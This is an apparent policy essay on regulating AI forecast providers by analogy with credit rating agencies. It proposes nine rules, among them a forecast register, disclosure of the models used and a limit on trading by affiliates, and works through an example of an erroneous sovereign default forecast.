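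Regulators also have reason to be cautious about small agencies. In August 2026 the SEC declined to register Egan-Jones to rate government and asset-backed securities (Egan-Jones 2026). The SEC had earlier questioned whether the firm had the money and managers to produce such ratings with integrity (Bloomberg Law's *SEC Questions Egan-Jones Over Bid to Again Rate Government Debt* (2026)). Egan-Jones expects to satisfy the SEC's concerns. But it lost the right to rate the same two classes in 2013, after the SEC found that its 2008 application claimed 200 ratings in them when it had published none.

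The EU tried to help small agencies directly. According to Regulation Tomorrow, a borrower that hires two or more agencies should consider one with less than 10% of the market, and must record its decision if it does not appoint one. Britain kept the rule after leaving the EU, and the three firms' share of revenue there fell only from 92.1% to 91.6% over three years. The rule does little when a borrower's investors want the familiar agencies.

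### Independence from governments

Governments are also borrowers, so agencies grade the same states that regulate and can prosecute them. When S&P downgraded the United States in August 2011, the Treasury said that "a judgment flawed by a $2 trillion error speaks for itself", and Treasury Secretary Timothy Geithner accused S&P of terrible judgement. Governments are entitled to criticise a rating, and S&P had made an error in its baseline. The difficulty came in February 2013, when the Justice Department sued S&P, but not Moody's, over its mortgage ratings. Moody's had kept the United States at its top grade.

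S&P argued that the suit was retaliation. Harold McGraw, the chairman of its parent company, said in court papers that Geithner had called him three days after the downgrade and warned that the government would look very carefully at S&P's conduct. Geithner's spokeswoman denied that he had threatened retaliation. The investigation had begun in 2009, well before the downgrade, and Moody's later settled similar claims, which weakens S&P's argument. S&P withdrew the accusation when it settled in 2015, but a withdrawal made as part of a settlement proves little, and no court decided what Geithner had said.

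The SEC's case against Egan-Jones raised the same suspicion, because it came in April 2012, less than three weeks after the firm had downgraded the United States for the second time. Whatever explains the timing, the charge was sound, because the SEC could document the false statements, which dated from 2008.

Italy prosecuted individual analysts. Police searched S&P's Milan office in January 2012, days after the agency had cut Italy's rating by two notches to BBB+. Prosecutors in the southern town of Trani accused S&P, several of its staff and a Fitch analyst of manipulating the market, partly by releasing negative reports while markets were open. They asked for prison sentences of up to three years. The court acquitted all the defendants in March 2017. Even so, an analyst who had watched them go through five years of legal costs and worry would have had a personal reason to rate Italy leniently.

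Governments' recent protests against downgrades have mostly been verbal. When Moody's took away the United States' last top rating in May 2025, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent dismissed ratings agencies as a lagging indicator. A White House spokesman attacked the economist Mark Zandi, who worked for a sister company of the agency and did not set the rating. France's government responded more mildly to downgrades by Fitch and S&P that autumn, and used them to press parliament to pass a budget.

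It is hard to show that political pressure changes ratings, because when an agency gives in, there is no downgrade to study. *The Home Bias in Sovereign Ratings* (Fuchs and Gehring, 2017) found that agencies favour their home countries and countries culturally close to them, but familiarity explains that pattern at least as well as political pressure does.

This history makes the ban on regulating the content of ratings easier to defend. The ban lets poor methods pass inspection, but it also stops a finance ministry from using the supervisor to order a better rating. Supervisors of AI forecasters can avoid part of this trade-off, because they can calculate a Brier score from recorded forecasts and outcomes without judging any method. Officials could still influence the score by choosing which questions count, so they should choose the questions before the answers are known.

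### Rules that already reach AI forecasters

EU law defines a credit rating as an opinion on creditworthiness that uses a defined system of categories, so an AI forecaster can probably publish a 3% default risk for a company or government without becoming a rating agency. If it translated that number into BBB, it would probably be issuing a credit rating. In 2018 ESMA fined five Nordic banks a total of €2.475 million for issuing credit ratings without approval, according to GlobalCapital's *ESMA fines Scandi banks for ‘shadow ratings’*. The banks had put their own grades in research for investors. Four of them appealed, and a review board agreed that this required registration but found that they had not been negligent, which removed the basis for their fines.

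The EU's rules on investment recommendations apply more widely, to anyone who publishes a recommendation or an opinion about the value of a share or bond, whether or not the publisher is a financial firm. The publisher must label forecasts as forecasts, state the main assumptions and disclose interests that could impair its objectivity. The rules would normally cover an AI forecaster's public claim that a bank's shares will probably halve, and they would have required a fund in Shah's position to disclose its short positions. They would usually not cover an election forecast, even though traders act on it.

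The EU's benchmark rules apply when a published figure determines what people pay under a financial contract or measures a fund's performance. A daily index of AI default forecasts could qualify if it determined derivative payouts. But since January 2026 the rules have mainly covered benchmarks used for at least €50 billion of contracts and funds, so they would not cover a new index at first.

The closest recent model for supervising AI forecasters is the EU's regulation of environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which took effect in July 2026. Providers need ESMA's authorisation and must disclose their methods, but the law does not prescribe which ones to use. Simmons & Simmons' *ESMA publishes fee and penalty rules for ESG ratings providers* (2026) describes the supervisory fees and the procedure for fines, which followed the same month. A score for a company's exposure to climate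 risk needs authorisation even if an AI produces it, but a bare probability that the company will pay a pollution fine may not.

In the United States, a provider whose tailored forecasts make it an investment adviser can register with the SEC regardless of how much money it manages, if it advises clients only through an interactive website. The SEC can then inspect its records and punish misleading claims about its performance. In March 2024 two advisers paid a total of $400,000 over false claims about their use of AI. One of them, Global Predictions, had advertised itself as the first regulated AI financial adviser.

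All these rules depend on a forecast's subject or form, and none requires a provider to show that its probabilities are calibrated.

### Licensing private judges of AI

Three American states passed laws in 2026 that rely on private bodies to check AI systems. Kalkar and colleagues describe their terms:

| Law | Who may do the checking | Who must have a check |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 (May) | Up to five organisations that the state approves for a pilot | Nobody, but companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil suits |
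| Illinois SB 315 (July) | Any competent auditor that is financially independent of the developer | Large developers of frontier models, every year from 2028 |
| California SB 813 (September) | Organisations that the state designates for their expertise, independence and documented methods | Nobody |

The states are testing different parts of the arrangement that made rating agencies powerful. Connecticut attaches a legal benefit to a private organisation's verdict, which is a small version of Partnoy's regulatory licence. A company that wants protection in court has a reason to look for the most lenient of the five organisations. Illinois makes outside evaluation compulsory but creates no authority to license evaluators, so much depends on how strictly the state interprets "competent" and "financially independent". California checks the evaluators but gives nobody a legal reason to hire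 one, so they will have to attract customers by reputation.

These laws license or regulate evaluators of AI systems, not AI forecasters. A start-up that sells default probabilities to banks needs no approval under any of them. The Illinois law covers the developers whose models many forecasters use, but its audits concern catastrophic risks, not calibration. A forecast provider could volunteer to be checked in Connecticut or California if an approved organisation were willing to examine forecasting accuracy.

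Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to one version of a system in one defined use, and that evaluators should reassess the system when it changes. That would be demanding for an AI forecaster, whose provider may replace the underlying model several times a year. Without a new assessment, though, a certificate for the old version would support the new one's reputation.

The pool of evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the AI companies, so approved bodies may share the developers' blind spots. A federal draft from June 2026 would go further than the states by protecting licensed evaluators from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct, much like the rating agencies' former exemption from prospectus liability. The state laws will produce little evidence before 2028, when the Illinois audits begin. The first useful evidence will be how many applicants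 the states reject and whether any evaluator reports that a paying client has failed.

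## Rules for AI forecast providers

The new state laws on evaluating AI do not require anyone to check whether AI forecasts are accurate, and no published proposal appears to add that requirement. Many of the parts needed for one already exist in credit rating laws and recent papers on AI. The table combines them into nine rules. "New" marks a rule, or part of one, that no law or published proposal seems to contain.

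| Rule | Text | Failure it answers | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | The other rules apply to a provider once a tripling of its forecasts would force users to move €50 million within a month. | Forecasts become influential before anyone supervises them | New |
| No copying | No law, regulation or standard contract may let one provider's forecast decide an outcome by itself. | Mechanical reliance | EU law for credit ratings; new for AI forecasts |
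| Slopes | Where a formula uses a forecast, the result must change gradually and rest on the average of many runs. | Cliff effects | The Financial Stability Board advises against rating triggers for large collateral calls; new for AI forecasts |
| Register | A provider must file each forecast, with the time, before anyone can act on it, and publish its scores. | Track records that nobody can check | EU law for public ratings; Lee and colleagues suggest a browsable history for AI forecasts |
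| Disclosure | A provider must state the models, main sources and number of runs behind a forecast, how far the runs differed, and what reaction from lenders it assumes. | Shared errors, forecast shopping and feedback | Partly in law for ratings; the number of runs is new |
| Trading and paid publication | A provider and its affiliates must wait until clients have had a forecast for a day before trading on it, then hold the position for 30 days; a client that publishes a forecast must publish every run it bought. | Conflicts of interest | EU law treats unpublished ratings as inside information; the rest is new |
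| Errors | A provider that learns of a material error must warn its clients and correct the forecast by a fixed deadline. | Known mistakes left in place | EU law for ratings; the deadlines are new |
| Liability | A provider pays for losses from a careless process, a hidden conflict or a known error, and obeying the other rules counts as evidence of care. | Victims who cannot recover their losses | Australian case law on ratings; Connecticut's pilot for AI systems |
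| Independence | Officials may score forecasts but not ask for different ones, and providers must publish every official contact about a forecast. | Government pressure | American and EU law bar supervisors from setting the content of ratings; the published contacts are new |

### Whom the rules cover

A supervisor would ask every institution that uses a provider's forecasts under a law, contract or written policy how much money it would have to move within a month if those forecasts tripled or fell to a third. The money could be collateral, extra capital or loans that its policy would refuse. The supervisor would add up the answers and apply the full rules to the provider if the total was €50 million or more. That threshold is a guess, and regulators should revise it once they have real answers.

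Other tests fit AI forecasts badly. Three people can run a forecaster on which billions depend, so a test based on firm size would miss it. A test that required a proven record would come too late, because Nechepurenko found that Polymarket's odds became influential before they became reliable. The EU's benchmark rules use the value of the contracts that refer to a figure, but €50 billion of contracts that respond gradually to a forecast may be less dangerous than €1 billion of contracts that respond abruptly at a threshold. The dependence test also gives users and providers a reason to soften their triggers, because that lowers the total.

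With a single threshold, a small increase in the total could subject a provider to every duty at once. A provider whose total is between €5 million and €50 million should therefore only have to keep the register and correct its errors. The duties should start six months after the supervisor tells the provider about the total, since a provider may not know what its clients do with its forecasts.

The test would miss a public forecast that discourages donors from supporting a treaty, because no contract or policy refers to it. Counting readers would not help much, since most don't act on what they read.

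Private forecasts need different treatment from private ratings. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 1060/2009* on rating agencies exempts a rating that one client orders and keeps to itself. Many lenders may privately buy much the same AI forecast, so the test adds up what they all report.

### What users may do with a forecast

A clearing house stands between the buyer and seller of a security and completes the trade if either fails. To protect itself, it collects collateral, called margin, from the member firms that trade through it. Under the regulation, clearing houses, banks, insurers and most other financial institutions must make their own credit assessments and may not "solely or mechanistically rely" on credit ratings.

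That ban probably doesn't cover AI forecasts, because a probability of default on its own does not fit the EU's definition of a credit rating. Extending the ban to published probabilities of default would fix this. The same regulation set a 2020 target for deleting every reference to ratings from EU law, provided regulators had found suitable alternatives. EU bank capital rules still use ratings, which suggests that a total ban on outside numbers would fail too.

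A workable ban lets institutions use a forecast without depending on it. A clearing house can take the median of the AI forecast, the default probability implied by market prices, and its own analysts' estimate. One extreme figure cannot push the median outside the range of the other two. The sloping schedule softens only small changes in the forecast, and would not limit the effect of a jump from one end of the slope to the other.

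### What providers must file and disclose

The European Union already runs a register for ratings. Agencies send each public rating to ESMA with the date and hour of publication, and ESMA posts it on a website. Ratings that agencies sell only to investors are exempt. The same exemption in a register for AI forecasts would leave most of them out. Instead of publishing a private forecast, a provider can file a digital fingerprint of it, a short code that reveals nothing about the forecast but no longer matches if anyone alters the forecast. Once the outcome is known, the provider reveals the forecast and the register scores it.

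*Foresight Arena* (2026) goes further by scoring AI forecasters on a blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation can rewrite. It uses live prediction-market questions, whose answers no model can have memorised. It also warns against judging forecasters by their trading profits, which depend on timing, bet size and appetite for risk as well as accuracy. Astral Codex Ten found that sellers of AI forecasts often quote such profits.

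Some events are too rare for forecasts of them to be scored. If a provider covers 60 governments that each have a 1% chance of default in a year, it should expect one default in about 20 months. In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, the economist Jason Abaluck (2026) faces the same problem with catastrophes caused by AI and proposes testing forecasters on related events that happen often. For governments, these could be missed deficit targets, rating downgrades and jumps in borrowing costs. Good forecasts of those events would be encouraging but would not prove that the default forecasts were right. The register should also separate short-term forecasts from long-term ones. The U.S. Code's *Registration of nationally recognized statistical rating organizations* similarly requires rating agencies to report performance figures over short, medium and long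 periods.

Providers should have to name the models their forecasts are built on. If a clearing house takes the median of three AI forecasts built on the same model, it in effect has only one forecast, and it can't discover this unless the providers say so. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026) discusses the "accountability horizon", the point beyond which a company cannot see who supplies its suppliers. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of general-purpose models to give technical information to companies that build on them, as Kalkar and colleagues point out. But nothing requires those companies to tell their clients which model they use. Providers should also list their main sources, because someone could publish misleading web pages for an AI forecaster to find, as Lee and colleagues warn.

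The trading rule has to cover prediction markets as well as bonds and shares. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI forecasting agent traded with real money on Kalshi for a month, so a provider could easily do the same. Nechepurenko notes that ordinary securities law does not apply to most trades on such markets. According to the newsletter Lawyer Ex Machina, members of Congress introduced several bills on prediction markets in 2026, including one that would ban certain officials, but not forecast providers, from trading event contracts.

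### One wrong number, without and with the rules

Suppose a provider forecasts each week the chance that a European government will default within a year. Its system runs on Friday, and the provider publishes the result at 8 a.m. on Monday. A clearing house guarantees trades in €20 billion of the government's bonds. It collects 4% margin while the forecast is below 2%, and 12% once it reaches 2%. An investment fund affiliated with the provider trades the bonds. The government plans to sell €5 billion of new ten-year bonds on Thursday.

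The forecast has been 1% for months. Then the national statistics office rearranges its debt table, the AI forecaster counts the same loans twice, and the forecast jumps to 6%.

Without the rules, the affiliate sees the new figure on Friday and sells €200 million of borrowed bonds. On Monday the clearing house demands another €1.6 billion from its members by the next morning. Some members sell bonds to raise the cash, other investors sell because they believe the forecast, and the price falls by 4%. The affiliate buys the bonds back and makes €8 million. That afternoon an official at the government's debt office emails the provider about the double counting. The provider says nothing, as Moody's did about its faulty code in 2007, and expects the next run to fix the number. On Thursday the government pays half a percentage point more on its new bonds, or €25 million a year for ten years. The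 next Monday the forecast returns to 1% without explanation.

With the rules, the same mistake goes as follows:

| Rule | What happens |
|---|---|
| Coverage | A tripled forecast would force members to find €1.6 billion under the old margin formula and €80 million under the new one below. Both exceed €50 million, so the rules apply. |
| No copying | The clearing house takes the median of the forecast (6%), the market's implied probability (1.2%) and its own estimate (0.8%). The median rises from 1% to 1.2%. |
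| Slopes | Margin is 4% up to a median of 1% and rises evenly to 12% at 5%. The call is €80 million. |
| Register | The provider files the forecast on Friday with the exact time, so an investigator can compare it with the affiliate's trades. |
| Disclosure | The provider publishes the results of its 20 runs and its main inputs, including debt of 140% of GDP. The debt office knows that the true figure is 70% and emails the provider on Monday afternoon. |
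| Trading | The affiliate may not sell until Tuesday morning and must then hold its position for 30 days, long after the price has recovered. |
| Errors | The provider warns its clients on Tuesday and reissues the forecast at 1%. The clearing house returns the €80 million on Wednesday, and the government sells its bonds on Thursday at close to the usual price. |
| Liability | Borrowing €80 million for a day at 5% costs the members about €11,000. If the provider had ignored the email, it would owe the government the extra interest on Thursday's bonds. |
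| Independence | The finance minister phones and asks the provider to stop covering the country. The provider publishes a note of the call and keeps forecasting. |

The protection is incomplete. If investors believe the 6% on Monday and sell, the market's implied probability might rise to 2.5%. The median would rise with it, and the call would be €600 million. The remaining protection comes mostly from correcting the error quickly. A five-working-day deadline for warnings is reasonable for most forecasts, but here the warning would come after the bond sale. A forecast used to set a payment therefore needs a deadline of one working day. The European Union is stricter about warnings: an agency that finds an error in its methods must tell ESMA and the affected borrowers immediately. But the agency then has up to six months to review the affected ratings, far longer than an AI forecaster needs.

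The list of inputs revealed the error. Averaging the 20 runs would not have caught it, because they all read the same table and made the same mistake. Their close agreement therefore made the 6% look more reliable than it was.

The affiliate could also try to profit from the correction by buying bonds cheaply on Monday evening, when the provider's staff already know the forecast is wrong. The trading rule also stops this, because the corrected figure is a new forecast that clients have not yet had for a day.

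The finance ministry may want to respond to the 6% forecast with one of its own. If it buys 20 runs from a rival provider whose typical answer is 1%, the lowest will usually be about 0.4%, assuming the same noise as in the earlier forecast-shopping example. Under the rule on paid publication, the ministry would have to publish all 20, so readers would see that the typical answer was 1%.

The official's email and the minister's call both go into the public log, but only the call is improper. Anyone should be free to report a mistake that others can check, as the US Treasury did with S&P's $2 trillion error in 2011. The European Union accepts ratings from a foreign country only if that country's law prevents its officials from interfering with the content of ratings.

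Whether the provider was careless depends on its checks. A check should have stopped the system when a debt ratio doubled in a week. Filing and correcting on time would count in the provider's favour, but evidence that it had no such check should outweigh both. This would protect providers less than the federal draft would protect licensed evaluators. Brundage and colleagues suggest a middle course for auditors and safety researchers, whose legal protection would depend on following established good practice and leave no gap in liability. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan gives a qualified defence of negligence as the right standard for companies that develop foundation models, but he is concerned with physical injury, so his article only indirectly supports applying that standard to money lost on a forecast.

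The rules would also have done harm if the 6% had been a correct early warning. The median would not have reflected it, and the clearing house would have held €1.52 billion less margin than under the old formula just before a default. The clearing house can reduce this risk by having its analysts investigate within a day whenever one of the three figures is more than double the median.

### A proposal to let forecasts trigger regulation

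Abaluck has published the most detailed plan for using AI forecasts in regulation, and it seems to conflict with the rule against copying. A public agency would run several AI forecasters inside the leading AI companies, with read-only access to code, training runs and research notes. Each would estimate the chance of particular disasters over the next one to twelve months if the company continued its plans. If the estimate passed a threshold, the company would have to pause frontier development until the estimate had fallen for a fixed period.

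The plan avoids several of the rating agencies' mistakes. Abaluck would use models from different developers and hide from the companies which ones he used. Before relying on the AI forecasters, the agency would have to test them against human ones. He would specify each question as precisely as a prediction-market contract. One example is whether, by June 2029, an incident will kill at least a million people, with access to a particular model playing a substantial part. He also asks for human superforecasters to supplement the models until the models match them.

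A small change in a forecast can still have a large effect if it crosses the trigger's threshold. Abaluck suggests that a single headline figure might be the highest of several risks, which would make false alarms more likely. Suppose the threshold is 2% and the dashboard tracks four risks, each with a typical forecast of 1% and the noise assumed in the earlier forecast-shopping example. On single runs, at least one of the four would cross the threshold about 28% of the time. Averaging ten runs would cut that to less than one in 10,000. But if forecasters shared an error, their forecasts could still cross the threshold together, and the events that matter most would be too rare to show whether the forecasts were accurate.

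A needless pause costs money and delays research, while a missed catastrophe could kill millions, so a regulator is justified in acting on weaker evidence than a clearing house should accept. It could set several thresholds, with the first bringing in inspectors, the second stopping new training runs, and only the highest pausing everything. Abaluck leaves the thresholds for later work, though he says that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. He also concedes that a conditional forecast can show that some action is needed without showing which one. His plan is compatible with the nine rules if a regulator that uses AI forecasts in this way must also register, score and correct them.

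### Objections

American providers would argue that the register and the disclosure rule force them to speak. In 1985 the Supreme Court allowed states to require factual, uncontroversial information in advertisements. But in 2014 a stricter federal appeals court struck down part of a rule that made companies say their products had not been found to be "conflict free", meaning free of minerals that finance armed groups in and around the Democratic Republic of Congo. A duty to disclose the number of runs and the name of a model would probably survive, because these are plain facts. A duty to publish an official score is more doubtful. The no-copying and slope rules don't raise this problem, because they bind clearing houses and regulators, not forecasters.

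Regulators can reduce the risk further by attaching the duties to the use of forecasts rather than their publication. Anyone could publish any forecast, but a regulated institution could use one in a formula only if its provider was registered. The European Union does this with ratings, which financial institutions may use for regulatory purposes only if the agency is registered. The drawback is that registration becomes a small version of the regulatory licence that Partnoy criticised. It would be worth less than an agency's licence, because no forecast could decide an outcome alone and any provider that met the standard could register. Providers should not be able to advertise registration as approval, just as EU law forbids agencies to use ESMA's name that way.

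Small AI providers have less reason to worry about compliance costs than small rating agencies do. A forecaster that already logs its work can file forecasts automatically, and running one weekly forecast 20 times each week at $8 a run costs about $8,300 a year. Staff to handle conflicts of interest and inspections cost more. The European Union charges rating agencies supervisory fees in proportion to revenue and can exempt those with fewer than 50 employees from some of its independence rules. Revenue-based fees would suit AI providers too, but an exemption based on headcount would excuse many of the most important ones.

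Anyone can download an AI model and run a forecaster without a provider. A hedge fund that does so and tells nobody is outside these rules, and mostly should be, since it bears its own losses. A clearing house that did the same would still have to follow the no-copying and slope rules, and it would count as its own provider for the register. The nine rules would not prevent hundreds of lenders from downloading the same model and making the same mistake, but bank supervisors could look for this by asking banks which models they use. One advantage of downloadable models is that the parties to a contract can deposit a fixed copy with a third party, as they can with a storm model.

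A provider could move to a country without such rules. The European Union addressed this problem for credit ratings by controlling their use. A registered European agency may endorse a rating from abroad only if the foreign work meets standards as strict as the EU's and there is an objective reason for doing it there. The European agency then takes full responsibility for the rating. The same approach would keep a foreign forecast out of a clearing house's formula unless a registered provider endorsed it, but investors could still read the forecast online and sell their bonds.

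Providers may also give overly cautious forecasts to protect themselves, as rating agencies seem to have done after the Dodd-Frank Act increased their liability. Holding providers liable only for careless work removes part of this incentive. To remove the rest, the register should publish how much a provider's Brier score improves on the scores it would get by quoting the average default rate for every borrower and by copying market prices, so that it gets no credit for doing either.

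Providers could still protect their scores by declining hard questions. Lee and colleagues want AI forecasters to be able to decline when they are unreliable, which would help users. The register can allow this and report what share of a common set of questions each provider answered.

### What to try first

The register needs no new law, so a group of providers and clients could start one voluntarily. Comparing providers reliably would take many questions. If two providers' Brier scores differed by 0.01 on average, and the difference had a standard deviation of 0.1 across questions, the register would need about 800 independent questions for an 80% chance of detecting it. Weekly forecasts of the same default do not count as independent. The register would be useful if a provider's score in one year predicted its score in the next, and if clients moved to providers with better scores. If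 clients ignored the scores, the case for compulsory registration would be much weaker.

Clearing houses could test the median and the slope without risking money by calculating margin under both the old and new formulas for a year while collecting only the old amount. The new formula should produce fewer large calls that the clearing house later reverses, without increasing the number of days on which a member's losses exceed its margin. If those days increased, the slope would need to start higher or rise faster.

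Supervisors can test the error rule by planting mistakes. Kalkar and colleagues suggest hiding proficiency tests among the routine work of AI evaluators. A supervisor could similarly report a false debt figure in a test copy of a provider's system and time the response. A reasonable target would be a warning within one working day in nine out of ten cases.

Testing the trading rule requires market data from before and after it takes effect. *ForesightFlow* (2026) proposes a score for detecting when people with private information are moving a prediction market's price, and suggests that regulators could use it. Researchers could combine such a score with the filing times in the register to see whether prices move in the hours between a forecast's completion and its release, though they would have to adapt it for bonds. A fall in those early movements would suggest that the rule works, but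 honest traders who reach the forecast's conclusion before its release would also cause some of them.

Liability for careless forecasts should come last, once the register has been running for a few years. Until then, a court would have little evidence of what a careful provider does.
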